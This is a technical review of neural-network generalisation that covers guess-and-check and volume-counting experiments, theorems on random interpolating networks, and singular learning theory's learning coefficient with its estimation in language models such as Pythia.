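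The large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients are then tiny and SGD nearly stops, often with the boundary between the classes very close to some training images. Guess and check doesn't have this problem because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this network by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class. The two sets of starting weights therefore give the same prior over classifiers, so the 13-point improvement in SGD must come from where training starts within the fibres and what the optimiser does from there.

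Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. They infer that the best solutions occupy only a small part of the interpolating volume.

Guess and check reached 83% accuracy with 16 examples. A learner that picked uniformly among all the classifiers that fit would be at 50%. In this experiment, the map accounts for the improvement from 50% to 83%, and well-initialised SGD accounts for the rest, up to 96%. This contradicts both the claim that the optimiser is secondary and the claim that it is responsible for everything.

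Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with at most 32 training images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or 24 from CIFAR10. Wider networks generalised better under SGD. Under guess and check, width barely changed test accuracy or the probability that a random network fits the data. Deeper networks generalised worse under guess and check, and the same or worse under SGD. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm of depth to the architecture, but stress that depth might still help when there is more data.

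Chiang and colleagues had reported that widening a network increases the share of good solutions. Peleg and Hein disagree with them about which networks to compare. If a ReLU network classifies every training point correctly, scaling up its weights can make its loss arbitrarily small, so both teams compared networks at equal values of a rescaled loss. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' weight norms, and accuracy rose with width when that loss was held fixed. Peleg and Hein divided them by the steepest slope of the function at the data points, and accuracy fell with width. Peleg and Hein's main conclusion relies on plain average test accuracy, which does not require choosing a rescaling.

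### Estimates from molecular dynamics

Guess and check cannot handle large training sets, but physicists have methods for estimating volumes far too small to find by random sampling. They call the logarithm of such a volume the entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of these methods to a small fully connected network for separating the points of two-dimensional spirals. Among parameters with zero training error, the test accuracy that occupied the largest volume was very high, and it increased with depth, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

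Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this approach to larger problems. They used molecular dynamics, which simulates how particles move under forces, with the network's parameters in place of the particles' positions. This let them estimate the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their classification and regression models, most of the volume at low training loss corresponded to networks that performed at least as well on test data as those trained with carefully tuned SGD. The published version (2026) reports that high-entropy states generally outperform networks trained by SGD and similar methods.

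That result is stronger than the volume hypothesis requires, since it implies that an ordinary optimiser can do worse than a random interpolating solution. The random solution's advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared when the network was wide enough. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD benefits from width but random sampling does not. It also makes the result less relevant to current practice, where networks are wide.

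Related work has found larger advantages in grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the long delay before generalisation to the formation of glass, in which a liquid cools too quickly to reach equilibrium. On this account, gradient-based optimisers reduce the loss so fast that they get stuck in solutions that don't generalise. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) made networks that had learned modular arithmetic memorise new, noisy data. High-entropy networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, fell to about 75%. Standard training is known to go wrong at first on these tasks, so they are favourable cases for random sampling.

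### Counting binary networks

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the negative results came from training sets of at most 32 examples and the positive ones from much larger sets. They studied the range in between, using networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so that volume is a count of weight settings. Their base network has 75,958 weights across a convolutional layer with six filters, a hidden layer of 64 neurons and an output layer for ten classes. A deeper version has a second convolutional layer, and a wider one has 128 hidden neurons.

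They wanted to know $g(A, Q)$, the number of weight settings that classify $A$ training examples and $Q$ test examples correctly. The base network has $2^{75{,}958}$ settings, a number with 22,866 digits, so nobody could check them all. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which Fugao Wang and David Landau published in 2001, estimates relative counts with a random walk that avoids places it has already visited often. It begins with $g = 1$ for every pair $(A, Q)$ and a factor $f = e \approx 2.718$, and repeats these steps:

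1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, between three and nine in these experiments.
2. Calculate the new training and test scores, $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min\bigl(1,\; g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\bigr)$, and otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Multiply $g$ by $f$ for the pair of scores the network now has, and add one to the number of visits to that pair.

If, by the current estimates, the new pair of scores is 100 times as common as the old one, the walk accepts the change only 1% of the time. Without this correction, it would spend nearly all its time among the most common scores and never find a perfect fit. With accurate values of $g$, the walk visits every pair equally often. When the visits are roughly even (typically when the least visited pair has at least 80% of the average), the algorithm resets the visit counts, replaces $f$ with $\sqrt{f}$ and continues with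 smaller corrections. Pakman and colleagues stopped after 17 reductions, when $\ln f$ had fallen from 1 to $2^{-17}$.

To save time, the researchers tracked only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a 10-percentage-point range around the peak. They split this range among four or six walkers, each on its own graphics processor, which regularly exchanged configurations where their ranges overlapped. The longest run still took 645 hours.

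Among networks with a perfect training score, the counts drop so steeply on both sides of the peak that a randomly chosen network almost certainly has a test accuracy close to the peak. The table compares this typical accuracy with that of networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set (GD) and on small batches (SGD). Both used the Adam optimiser with a standard technique for binary weights. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing in ten classes.

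| Data and training examples | Network | Random | GD | SGD | SGD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | Base | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| | Deeper | 29.5% | 55.2% | 46.2% | 16.7 |
| | Wider | 30.9% | 59.5% | 58.0% | 27.1 |
| MNIST, 300 | Base | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| | Deeper | 70.5% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 6.5 |
| | Wider | 68.7% | 84.1% | 83.6% | 14.9 |
| MNIST, 600 | Base | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 6.7 |
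| | Deeper | 72.9% | 85.5% | 80.0% | 7.1 |
| | Wider | 77.1% | 89.0% | 87.3% | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | Base | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 24.6 |
| | Deeper | 32.4% | 53.6% | 49.9% | 17.5 |
| | Wider | 33.4% | 61.2% | 59.0% | 25.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | Base | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 7.3 |
| | Deeper | 61.5% | 72.8% | 67.6% | 6.1 |
| | Wider | 62.0% | 77.5% | 76.9% | 14.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | Base | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
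| | Deeper | 65.6% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 6.8 |
| | Wider | 68.1% | 79.6% | 79.8% | 11.7 |

SGD's lead averages 23 points with 30 examples, 10 with 300 and 8 with 600. The leads of both GD and SGD shrank in every case between 30 and 300 examples, but 4 of the 12 leads grew between 300 and 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

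The strength of the trend depends on how one measures it. With 30 MNIST examples, the random base network covers 40% of the distance from chance accuracy (10%) to SGD's accuracy. With 600 examples, it covers 91%. But the gap between two accuracies tends to shrink as both approach 100%, so one should also compare errors. On MNIST, random networks made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as GD with 30 examples and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600, so GD's advantage grew by that measure. On Fashion-MNIST, GD's advantage shrank by either measure.

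The experiment doesn't fully reconcile the earlier results either. Gradient training was ahead in all 36 comparisons, whereas random networks caught up in Yang and colleagues' work. Larger training sets might close the gap, but the two studies also differ in their weights, tasks and optimisers. The wider binary network usually had slightly higher random accuracy than the base network, whereas width hardly affected guess and check in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular networks and datasets.

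### Theorems about random interpolating networks

The experiments are limited to networks smaller than realistic ones, but there are theorems that apply at realistic sizes. These theorems explain why a random network that fits its training data exactly could generalise even though it has far more parameters than training examples.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the main idea with bit strings. Suppose every model is a string of 20 random bits, and a computer reads it only as far as a marker that means "end". A function whose description takes 8 bits, including the marker, leaves 12 bits that can be anything. It has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ copies among the $2^{20}$ strings, so its probability is 1/256. A function that needs 16 bits has only 16 copies and a probability of 1/65,536. These probabilities would be the same if the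 strings were 1,000 bits long. Uniformly random bits therefore favour functions with short descriptions, because those leave more bits unused.

In a neural network, unused neurons play the role of the unused bits. For example, a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, one output and no biases has 1,100 weights. Suppose each weight is −1, 0 or 1, and a "teacher" network with only two hidden neurons produces all the correct labels. The large network computes the same function if two of its neurons copy the teacher's and the other 98 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 20 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, and the remaining 980 can take any values. The teacher's function therefore has at least $3^{980}$ copies, and its probability $\tilde p$ is at least $3^{-120}$, whereas a function that needs all 100 neurons has no weights freed in this way.

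This probability determines how many training examples guess and check needs. It takes about $1/\tilde p$ draws to find the teacher's function, which always fits, so guess and check has usually stopped by then. In effect it chooses from a list of about $1/\tilde p$ functions that was fixed before anyone looked at the data. A function with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $N$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The chance that any bad function on the list fits is therefore at most about $e^{-\varepsilon N}/\tilde p$. Buzaglo and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem: the error is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

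$$N > \frac{\ln(1/\tilde p) + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon} .$$

The example network needs about 1,430 training examples for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. A standard bound that counts all $3^{1100}$ weight settings equally would require about 12,100.

For deeper networks, the result depends on how the network is parameterised. If each neuron has an extra multiplier, setting the multiplier and the bias to zero switches the neuron off, so switching off an unused neuron requires fixing only two parameters. Without multipliers, the neurons that copy the teacher's must also have zero weights from every unused neuron in the previous layer. The number of examples the guarantee requires grows roughly with the size of the teacher plus the total width of the large network when there are multipliers, and considerably faster when there are none. The parameter-function map therefore affects the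 guarantee even when both versions can express the same functions.

The theorem requires a small teacher, and nobody knows whether one exists for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that, for their bound to match ResNet50's actual error of 25% on ImageNet, the teacher could have no more than about 159,000 parameters, with a twentieth of ResNet50's channels in each layer. They point out that standard training might not find such a network even if it existed.

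The counting argument breaks down for continuous weights, because a random weight is never exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solved this problem by counting near-copies. They assume that a ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ approximates the correct function closely, and they draw the parameters of a larger network, of width $W$ and depth $D$, uniformly from those that fit $n$ training examples to a given precision. If small changes to the small network's weights barely affect its output, the larger network has a region of positive volume that computes nearly the same function. They proved that, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the larger network misses the required precision is at most of order

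$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs. With $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, whereas the large network has about 10 million parameters. The factor $d$ is there because a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. If several small networks explain the data, the bound holds for each of them, so the best one counts.

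Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt $m$ of the labels by a limited amount, and require the network to fit the corrupted labels as well. The bound becomes $W(wD + m)d/n$. To prove this, they add a component to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted example and leaves the function unchanged elsewhere. If a constant share $\epsilon$ of the labels is corrupted and the depth grows with the data, the bound approaches $W\epsilon$. For a network of width 1,000, it is then informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

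Another theorem shows that random sampling can fail where gradient descent succeeds. In *Do neural networks need gradient descent to generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, where a product of matrices has to reproduce the known entries of a table and predict the missing ones. They proved that random sampling ("guess and check") generalises worse as the matrices get wider, but better as more matrices are multiplied together.

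A two-by-two table with one missing entry shows why width can hurt generalisation. The top row is 1 and 2, and the entry below the 1 is 3. If each entry is a product $a_i b_j$, the missing entry must be $2 \times 3 / 1 = 6$. In a wider model, each entry is a sum of many such products with independent random weights, scaled to keep its typical size fixed. By the central limit theorem, the four entries then behave almost like independent random numbers. Guess and check can still find weights that match the three known entries, but those entries barely constrain the missing one.

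Under these theorems, the main condition for random interpolating networks to generalise is that a small explanation exists. When this condition holds and there is enough data, the share of interpolating parameters that generalise badly shrinks exponentially with the size of the training set. An optimiser would then have to be strongly biased towards bad solutions to find one. This doesn't prove that SGD generalises, because SGD doesn't sample uniformly and often reached untypical solutions in the experiments. In most of those experiments, the untypical solutions were better than typical ones.

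### How much of the starting point survives training

If the map's bias explains how trained networks behave, one might expect some of that bias to survive training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) tests how much a trained network still depends on the scale of its random starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR10 with 25 scales, five optimisers and five batch sizes, using ten random seeds for each combination.

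With a low learning rate and batches of 128, plain SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels at every starting scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs left this gap almost unchanged. Under the same conditions, test accuracy varied by only 4 to 5 points for Adam, AdamW and Muon, which rescale their gradient steps. Under a standard recipe with a larger learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, SGD's accuracy varied by 0.0 points across starting scales and was 94.2%, the highest in the study.

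Das and colleagues explain the pattern with the two-weight model $abx$, where gradient flow conserves $a^2 - b^2$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ makes this quantity shrink as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. With $\lambda = 0.0005$ and a learning rate of 0.1, it halves about every 6,900 steps. The finite steps of SGD also reduce it, but only in proportion to the square of the learning rate, which is why 5,000 epochs at a low rate made so little difference. Adam breaks the symmetry behind the conservation law and changes the quantity in proportion to the learning rate itself.

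From this they conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the map at initialisation. But the experiment shows only that good training recipes erase the effect of where on a fibre training starts. These networks use batch normalisation, which cancels the overall scale of the weights in the layer before it. Changing the starting scale therefore mostly moves the starting point along a fibre, as in Peleg and Hein's experiment, and hardly changes which functions a random network computes. Because the map's preference among functions was nearly the same in all the runs, the experiment does not show that these recipes erase that preference.

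The results are still a problem for a strong version of the volume hypothesis. If nearly all interpolating parameters generalised well, SGD would have had trouble finding ones with 58.6% accuracy. SGD might have found a rare bad region, since large starting weights confine slow training to a small part of parameter space, but then the optimiser and its settings have to be part of the explanation.

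### Whether the volume hypothesis is circular

Pakman and colleagues also argue that the hypothesis they tested is, as a basic explanation, "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a solution generalises depends on the correct answers to new inputs, and the training set doesn't determine those. For the classifier with one training example, if the correct answer at $x = 0.8$ is "yes", good solutions fill 75% of the interpolating volume for $wx$ and 53% for $abx$. If it is "no", they fill 25% and 47%. The networks, the training data and the volumes are the same in both cases, so the map alone can't determine whether good solutions fill most of the volume.

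One proposal is that simplicity bias explains generalisation, and that large volume in parameter space is a consequence of this bias. The function prior exists before anyone chooses a task, and its bias can be measured without test labels. If the prior favours simple functions and the correct function is simple, then solutions that generalise will occupy a large volume.

The charge of circularity is fair against anyone who explains generalisation only by saying that good solutions have a large volume. The experiments are still informative, because the claim that typical interpolating networks match SGD can be false for a particular task, as it was in Peleg and Hein's experiment. The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues avoids the circularity by deriving the large volume of good solutions from a separate assumption, that a small network could produce the labels. No measurement of the map can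 show whether real tasks satisfy an assumption of this kind.

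## How much volume surrounds a trained network

Researchers can study the volume around one trained network, although nobody can add up the volume of all the good solutions of a large language model. They ask how far the network's parameters can move before the loss rises by more than some tolerance $\epsilon$. If the parameters can move far in most directions, the training data constrained them only weakly, and the network is simple in that sense.

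### Why counting parameters fails

Let $K(\theta)$ be the excess loss, which is the average loss over all possible data at $\theta$ minus the same average at the trained parameters. Classical statistics assumes that models are regular, meaning that different parameter vectors always give different functions and every small change in the parameters changes the function to first order. Near the best parameters, the excess loss of a regular model with $d$ parameters curves upwards in all $d$ directions. The parameters within the tolerance $\epsilon$ form an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$. The exponent $d/2$ is therefore the classical measure of a model's complexity.

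Neural networks break both conditions, because their fibres contain whole curves and surfaces of parameters. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers such models. Its central result is that the volume within the tolerance behaves as

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1} \qquad \text{as } \epsilon \to 0 .$$

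The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. In a regular model $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, and degeneracy makes $\lambda$ smaller.

In many cases $\lambda$ is easy to calculate. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Murfet gives the example of a model with ten parameters whose excess loss is a sum of eight squares. The loss is constant along the other two directions, so $\lambda = 8/2 = 4$. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, prove more generally that if the rank of the Jacobian stays at $k$ near the trained parameters, then $\lambda = k/2$. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2.

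The learning coefficient $\lambda$ also has an advantage over curvature as a measure of flatness. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Curvature can change, so measuring the weights in different units can make the same minimum look sharper.

### Three cases with two weights

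We draw two weights uniformly from $[-1, 1]$ and compare three cases. In the first, the weights are independent slopes for two inputs, both with target zero, and the excess loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The other two cases use the model $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights, with excess loss $(ab)^2$ for a target slope of 0 and $(ab - 0.5)^2$ for a target slope of 0.5. The table gives the share of draws whose excess loss is within the tolerance.

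| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Two independent weights | $abx$, target 0 | $abx$, target 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% | 7.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% | 0.69% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% | 0.069% |
| Learning coefficient $\lambda$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiplicity $m$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For independent weights, the region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so a tolerance 100 times smaller leaves 100 times less volume. With a target of 0.5, the region is a thin strip along a hyperbola. Only its width shrinks, in proportion to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so the same reduction in tolerance leaves 10 times less volume.

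With a target of 0, the condition is $|ab| \le \sqrt\epsilon$. The formula from the section on random weights then gives a share of

$$\sqrt\epsilon\left(1 + \tfrac12\log\frac1\epsilon\right).$$

The exponent is still 1/2, but the logarithm makes the volume shrink more slowly, which is what a multiplicity $m$ of 2 means. The logarithm comes from the origin, where the two axes of the zero fibre cross. Around $(1, 0)$, away from the crossing, the multiplicity is 1. The volume around the origin still shrinks, even though the functional dimension there is 0. For a product of ten weights with target 0, $\lambda$ is still 1/2 but $m$ is 10, which is why such products are so often close to zero.

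The one-weight model $wx$ also has $\lambda = 1/2$. By this measure, the second weight in $abx$ adds no complexity, although it doubles the parameter count.

### The free energy

The learning coefficient matters for Bayesian learning because it determines how much posterior probability a region of parameter space receives. After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner multiplies the prior density of each parameter vector by $e^{-nL_n(\theta)}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples. Adding this up over a region gives the region's total weight, and minus the logarithm of the total is its free energy, $F$. A lower free energy means a higher probability. For the region around a solution with parameters $\theta^*$,

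$$F \approx nL_n(\theta^*) + \lambda \log n ,$$

with a smaller correction of $-(m-1)\log\log n$.

The second term follows from the volume law. The likelihood of a parameter vector with excess loss $K$ is about $e^{-nK}$ times that of the best one, so after $n$ examples only vectors with $K$ below roughly $1/n$ still contribute much. Their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$, and the second term is minus the logarithm of that volume, $\lambda\log n$. Classical statistics has $\frac d2 \log n$ instead, which relies on approximating the posterior by a bell curve. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025) point out in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* that this approximation does not work for singular models.

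Every solution in a regular model has the same $\lambda$, but solutions in a singular model can have different values, and the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.5 and $\lambda = 2$, while a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and $\lambda = 20$.

| Examples $n$ | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
|---|---|---|
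| 100 | 59 | 132 |
| 1,000 | 514 | 538 |
| 1,290 | 659 | 659 |
| 2,000 | 1,015 | 952 |

The complex solution has the lower loss throughout, but it becomes the more probable one only after about 1,290 examples. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At 1,200 examples the odds are about 2,000 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 1,400 they are about 15,000 to 1 for the complex one. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with physics. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ is more probable. *Patterning* (2026) describes this principle using Watanabe's term, internal model selection.

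The same coefficient also helps predict error on new data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) restates Watanabe's result that a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new examples is about $\lambda/n$. For 1,000 parameters and 10,000 training examples, the classical value of $\lambda$ is 500, which gives an excess loss of about $500/10{,}000 = 0.05$. If $\lambda$ is 50, the excess loss is about 0.005. Researchers disagree about how much of the success of real networks this explains, as the next section discusses.

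These results rest on several assumptions:

- The learner is Bayesian. SGD is not, and Murfet says that carrying the predictions over to SGD is not a rigorous step.
- The loss is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series in the parameters. ReLU has a corner at zero, so ReLU networks do not generally qualify, though networks with smooth activations such as tanh can.
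- The parameters lie in a bounded region.
- The examples are independent. Successive words in a text are not, so Urdshals and colleagues treat each full context window as one example.
- The number of examples goes to infinity while the network stays the same size.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

Mathematicians can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, deep linear networks and factor analysis among them, and adds a method for models with two parameters. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds on $\lambda$ at some singular points of three-layer networks.

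For other networks, researchers use an estimator that Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced. It samples parameter vectors $\theta$ near the trained ones, $\theta^*$, with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right),$$

and computes

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average } L_n(\theta) - L_n(\theta^*)\bigr).$$

The number $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, so a larger $\beta$ makes the sampler avoid high losses more strongly, while $\gamma$ sets how strongly the sampler is kept near the trained parameters.

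A model with one weight shows why this works. If the excess loss is $w^2$ and the tie is negligible, the samples follow a bell curve and $w^2$ averages $1/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2, the correct $\lambda$. If the excess loss is $w^4$, the same calculation gives 1/4.

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At each step it moves the parameters down the gradient on a small batch, pulls them slightly back towards $\theta^*$, and adds random noise. Urdshals and colleagues ran a variant of SGLD on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. One estimate for the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 processor.

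### Measurements in language models and the link to compression

The estimates first proved useful for tracking training. In Filan's interview, Murfet describes transformers with about three million parameters whose training divides into four or five stages that are mostly invisible in the loss curve. Ji and colleagues report that by 2026 researchers had applied the estimator or related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model of 9 billion. In all but the smallest Pythia models, the estimated $\lambda$ rises smoothly during training, so the network becomes more complex as it learns.

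Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimates against a different measure of complexity, how far one can compress a network. The connection comes from coding theory. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a dataset to someone who has the same architecture. The sender can first transmit a parameter vector and then use the resulting network to encode the data compactly. With $n$ examples, it is wasteful to specify the function more precisely than an excess loss of about $1/n$. In a regular model this takes $\frac12\log n$ per parameter. Urdshals and colleagues prove that for singular models there is a code with a total overhead of $\lambda\log n$, to leading order, if some parameter vector describes the data exactly. They also argue, less formally, that one can store the weights with about

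$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\epsilon$$

bits each before the loss rises by $\epsilon$.

In the experiment, they rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated $\lambda$ needed more values. The relationship was close to linear over wide ranges of checkpoints, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98, although the fits leave out some checkpoints. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a similar but looser pattern. Randomly removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare.

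This is encouraging, but the straight lines are weaker evidence than they look, because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves when they plotted compressibility against the training step instead of $\lambda$. The estimates of $\lambda$ also cannot be right in absolute terms. They are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. With $\lambda = 500$, a billion parameters and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the formula would allow less than a millionth of a bit per weight.

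### How reliable the estimates are

The best test uses deep linear networks, where exact values exist. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared five samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Each sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. A version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each parameter, like the one used for Pythia, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also ranked solutions more accurately, which is what matters when comparing checkpoints.

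No theorem guarantees this success. The usual convergence proofs for SGLD assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate such limits. Plain SGLD underestimated $\lambda$ at the most degenerate solutions, while the adaptive version overestimated it at less degenerate ones. In a small transformer, where the true value is unknown, plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number without any warning.

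A further problem in language models is that the estimate depends on $\beta$ in practice, though in theory it hardly should. The only value with a theoretical justification is $\beta = 1/\log n$, but Urdshals and colleagues found it too small for stable estimates in their setting and used $n\beta = 30$. By the definition of the estimator, a $\hat\lambda$ of 100 then means that the sampled networks had a loss about 3.3 higher than the trained one. An increase of that size in a language model's per-token loss is a severe drop in ability, so the samples do not describe the immediate surroundings of the trained network.

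Ji and colleagues examined this problem in Pythia-1B, using text made of nested brackets. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they constrained the sampler tightly enough to preserve the predictions, its results reflected little except the constraint. They therefore measured each of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward layers separately, within a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same.

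Inside that region, the loss was almost exactly a quadratic bowl. In such a bowl, the estimate effectively counts the directions steep enough to matter at a given temperature, and it should level off at $\lambda$ as the temperature falls. It did not level off, because the bowl's directions range from steep to flat without a gap. In the range they studied most closely, each tenfold increase in $\beta$ made the estimate about four times larger. The true $\lambda$ of these components, if it describes them at all, lies beyond the scales anyone has measured.

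When Ji and colleagues switched off components, those with a higher estimated $\lambda$ still tended to matter more, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### The probability of drawing a trained network at random

The learning coefficient measures how fast the volume shrinks, not how large it is. Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose estimated the volume itself in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They defined a network's neighbourhood as the set of weights that keep the KL divergence between the original and altered networks' outputs below 0.01, then estimated the probability that randomly initialised weights would fall inside it.

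Their method starts at the trained parameters, picks a random direction, and finds the distance $r$ at which the divergence reaches the limit. In a space with $N$ dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over all directions. (For weights drawn from a bell curve, an integral along each direction replaces $r^N$.)

A few rare directions dominate the average. In a network with 31 million parameters, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes more than $10^{130{,}000}$ times as much. A small sample almost always misses the longest directions and so gives an estimate that is too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They found those directions using gradient statistics that the Adam optimiser already stores during training.

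They applied the method to a network with 4,810 parameters for handwritten digits, an image classifier with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M. For Pythia 31M, the probability was about

$$\frac{1}{10^{360{,}000{,}000}} .$$

That is almost twelve decimal digits for each parameter, but networks usually keep working with weights rounded to three or four digits. The true probability may therefore be far higher, though trained weights far outside the usual starting range would lower it.

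Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute number. The volume shrank during training, as expected if the network was taking in information. Scherlis and Belrose also trained a "poisoned" image classifier, which fit its training images but did badly on a separate set. It ended training with a smaller volume than the normal classifier, even when they measured the divergence on ordinary test images. This fits the volume hypothesis, but it is only one comparison, and the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training.

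When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit $\epsilon$ on the divergence, the volume grew roughly as $\epsilon^{N/2}$, as in a regular model. This seems to contradict the much smaller estimates of $\lambda$. They suggest that the difference comes from using divergence instead of loss, or from the bell-curve distribution of weights, which limits how much the flat directions can contribute to the volume.

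The sampling method may also be responsible. In $abx$, a random direction from $(1, 1)$ almost never runs exactly along the hyperbola. In any other direction the divergence rises quadratically for small steps, so $r$ is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ and $r^2$ to $\epsilon$. That would give an exponent of 1, although the correct value is 1/2. The average over all directions gives 1/2 only because it includes the few that run nearly parallel to the hyperbola. Those directions are easy to sample when there are two weights, but a thousand samples will probably miss them when there are 31 million.

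### Whether real networks are in the theory's regime

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the mathematics of singular learning theory but doubts that it describes realistic networks. In the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he points out that the theorems apply to a fixed network as the amount of data grows without limit. Real networks have very many parameters, and in the worst case the amount of data needed for the formula to hold grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

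The theorems also require the degeneracy to be exact. If the two weights of the running example are tied together, so that $f(x) = a^2x$, a target slope of 0 gives an excess loss of $a^4$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. A target slope of 0.01 gives ordinary quadratic minima at $a = \pm 0.1$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. At a tolerance of 0.01 the two cases are almost the same, with 32% of values of $a$ between −1 and 1 qualifying for the first target and 33% for the second. At a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ the shares are 1% and 0.1%. A learner with far fewer than 10,000 examples would behave as if $\lambda$ were 1/4 for the second target, even though the theorem correctly gives 1/2 for unlimited data.

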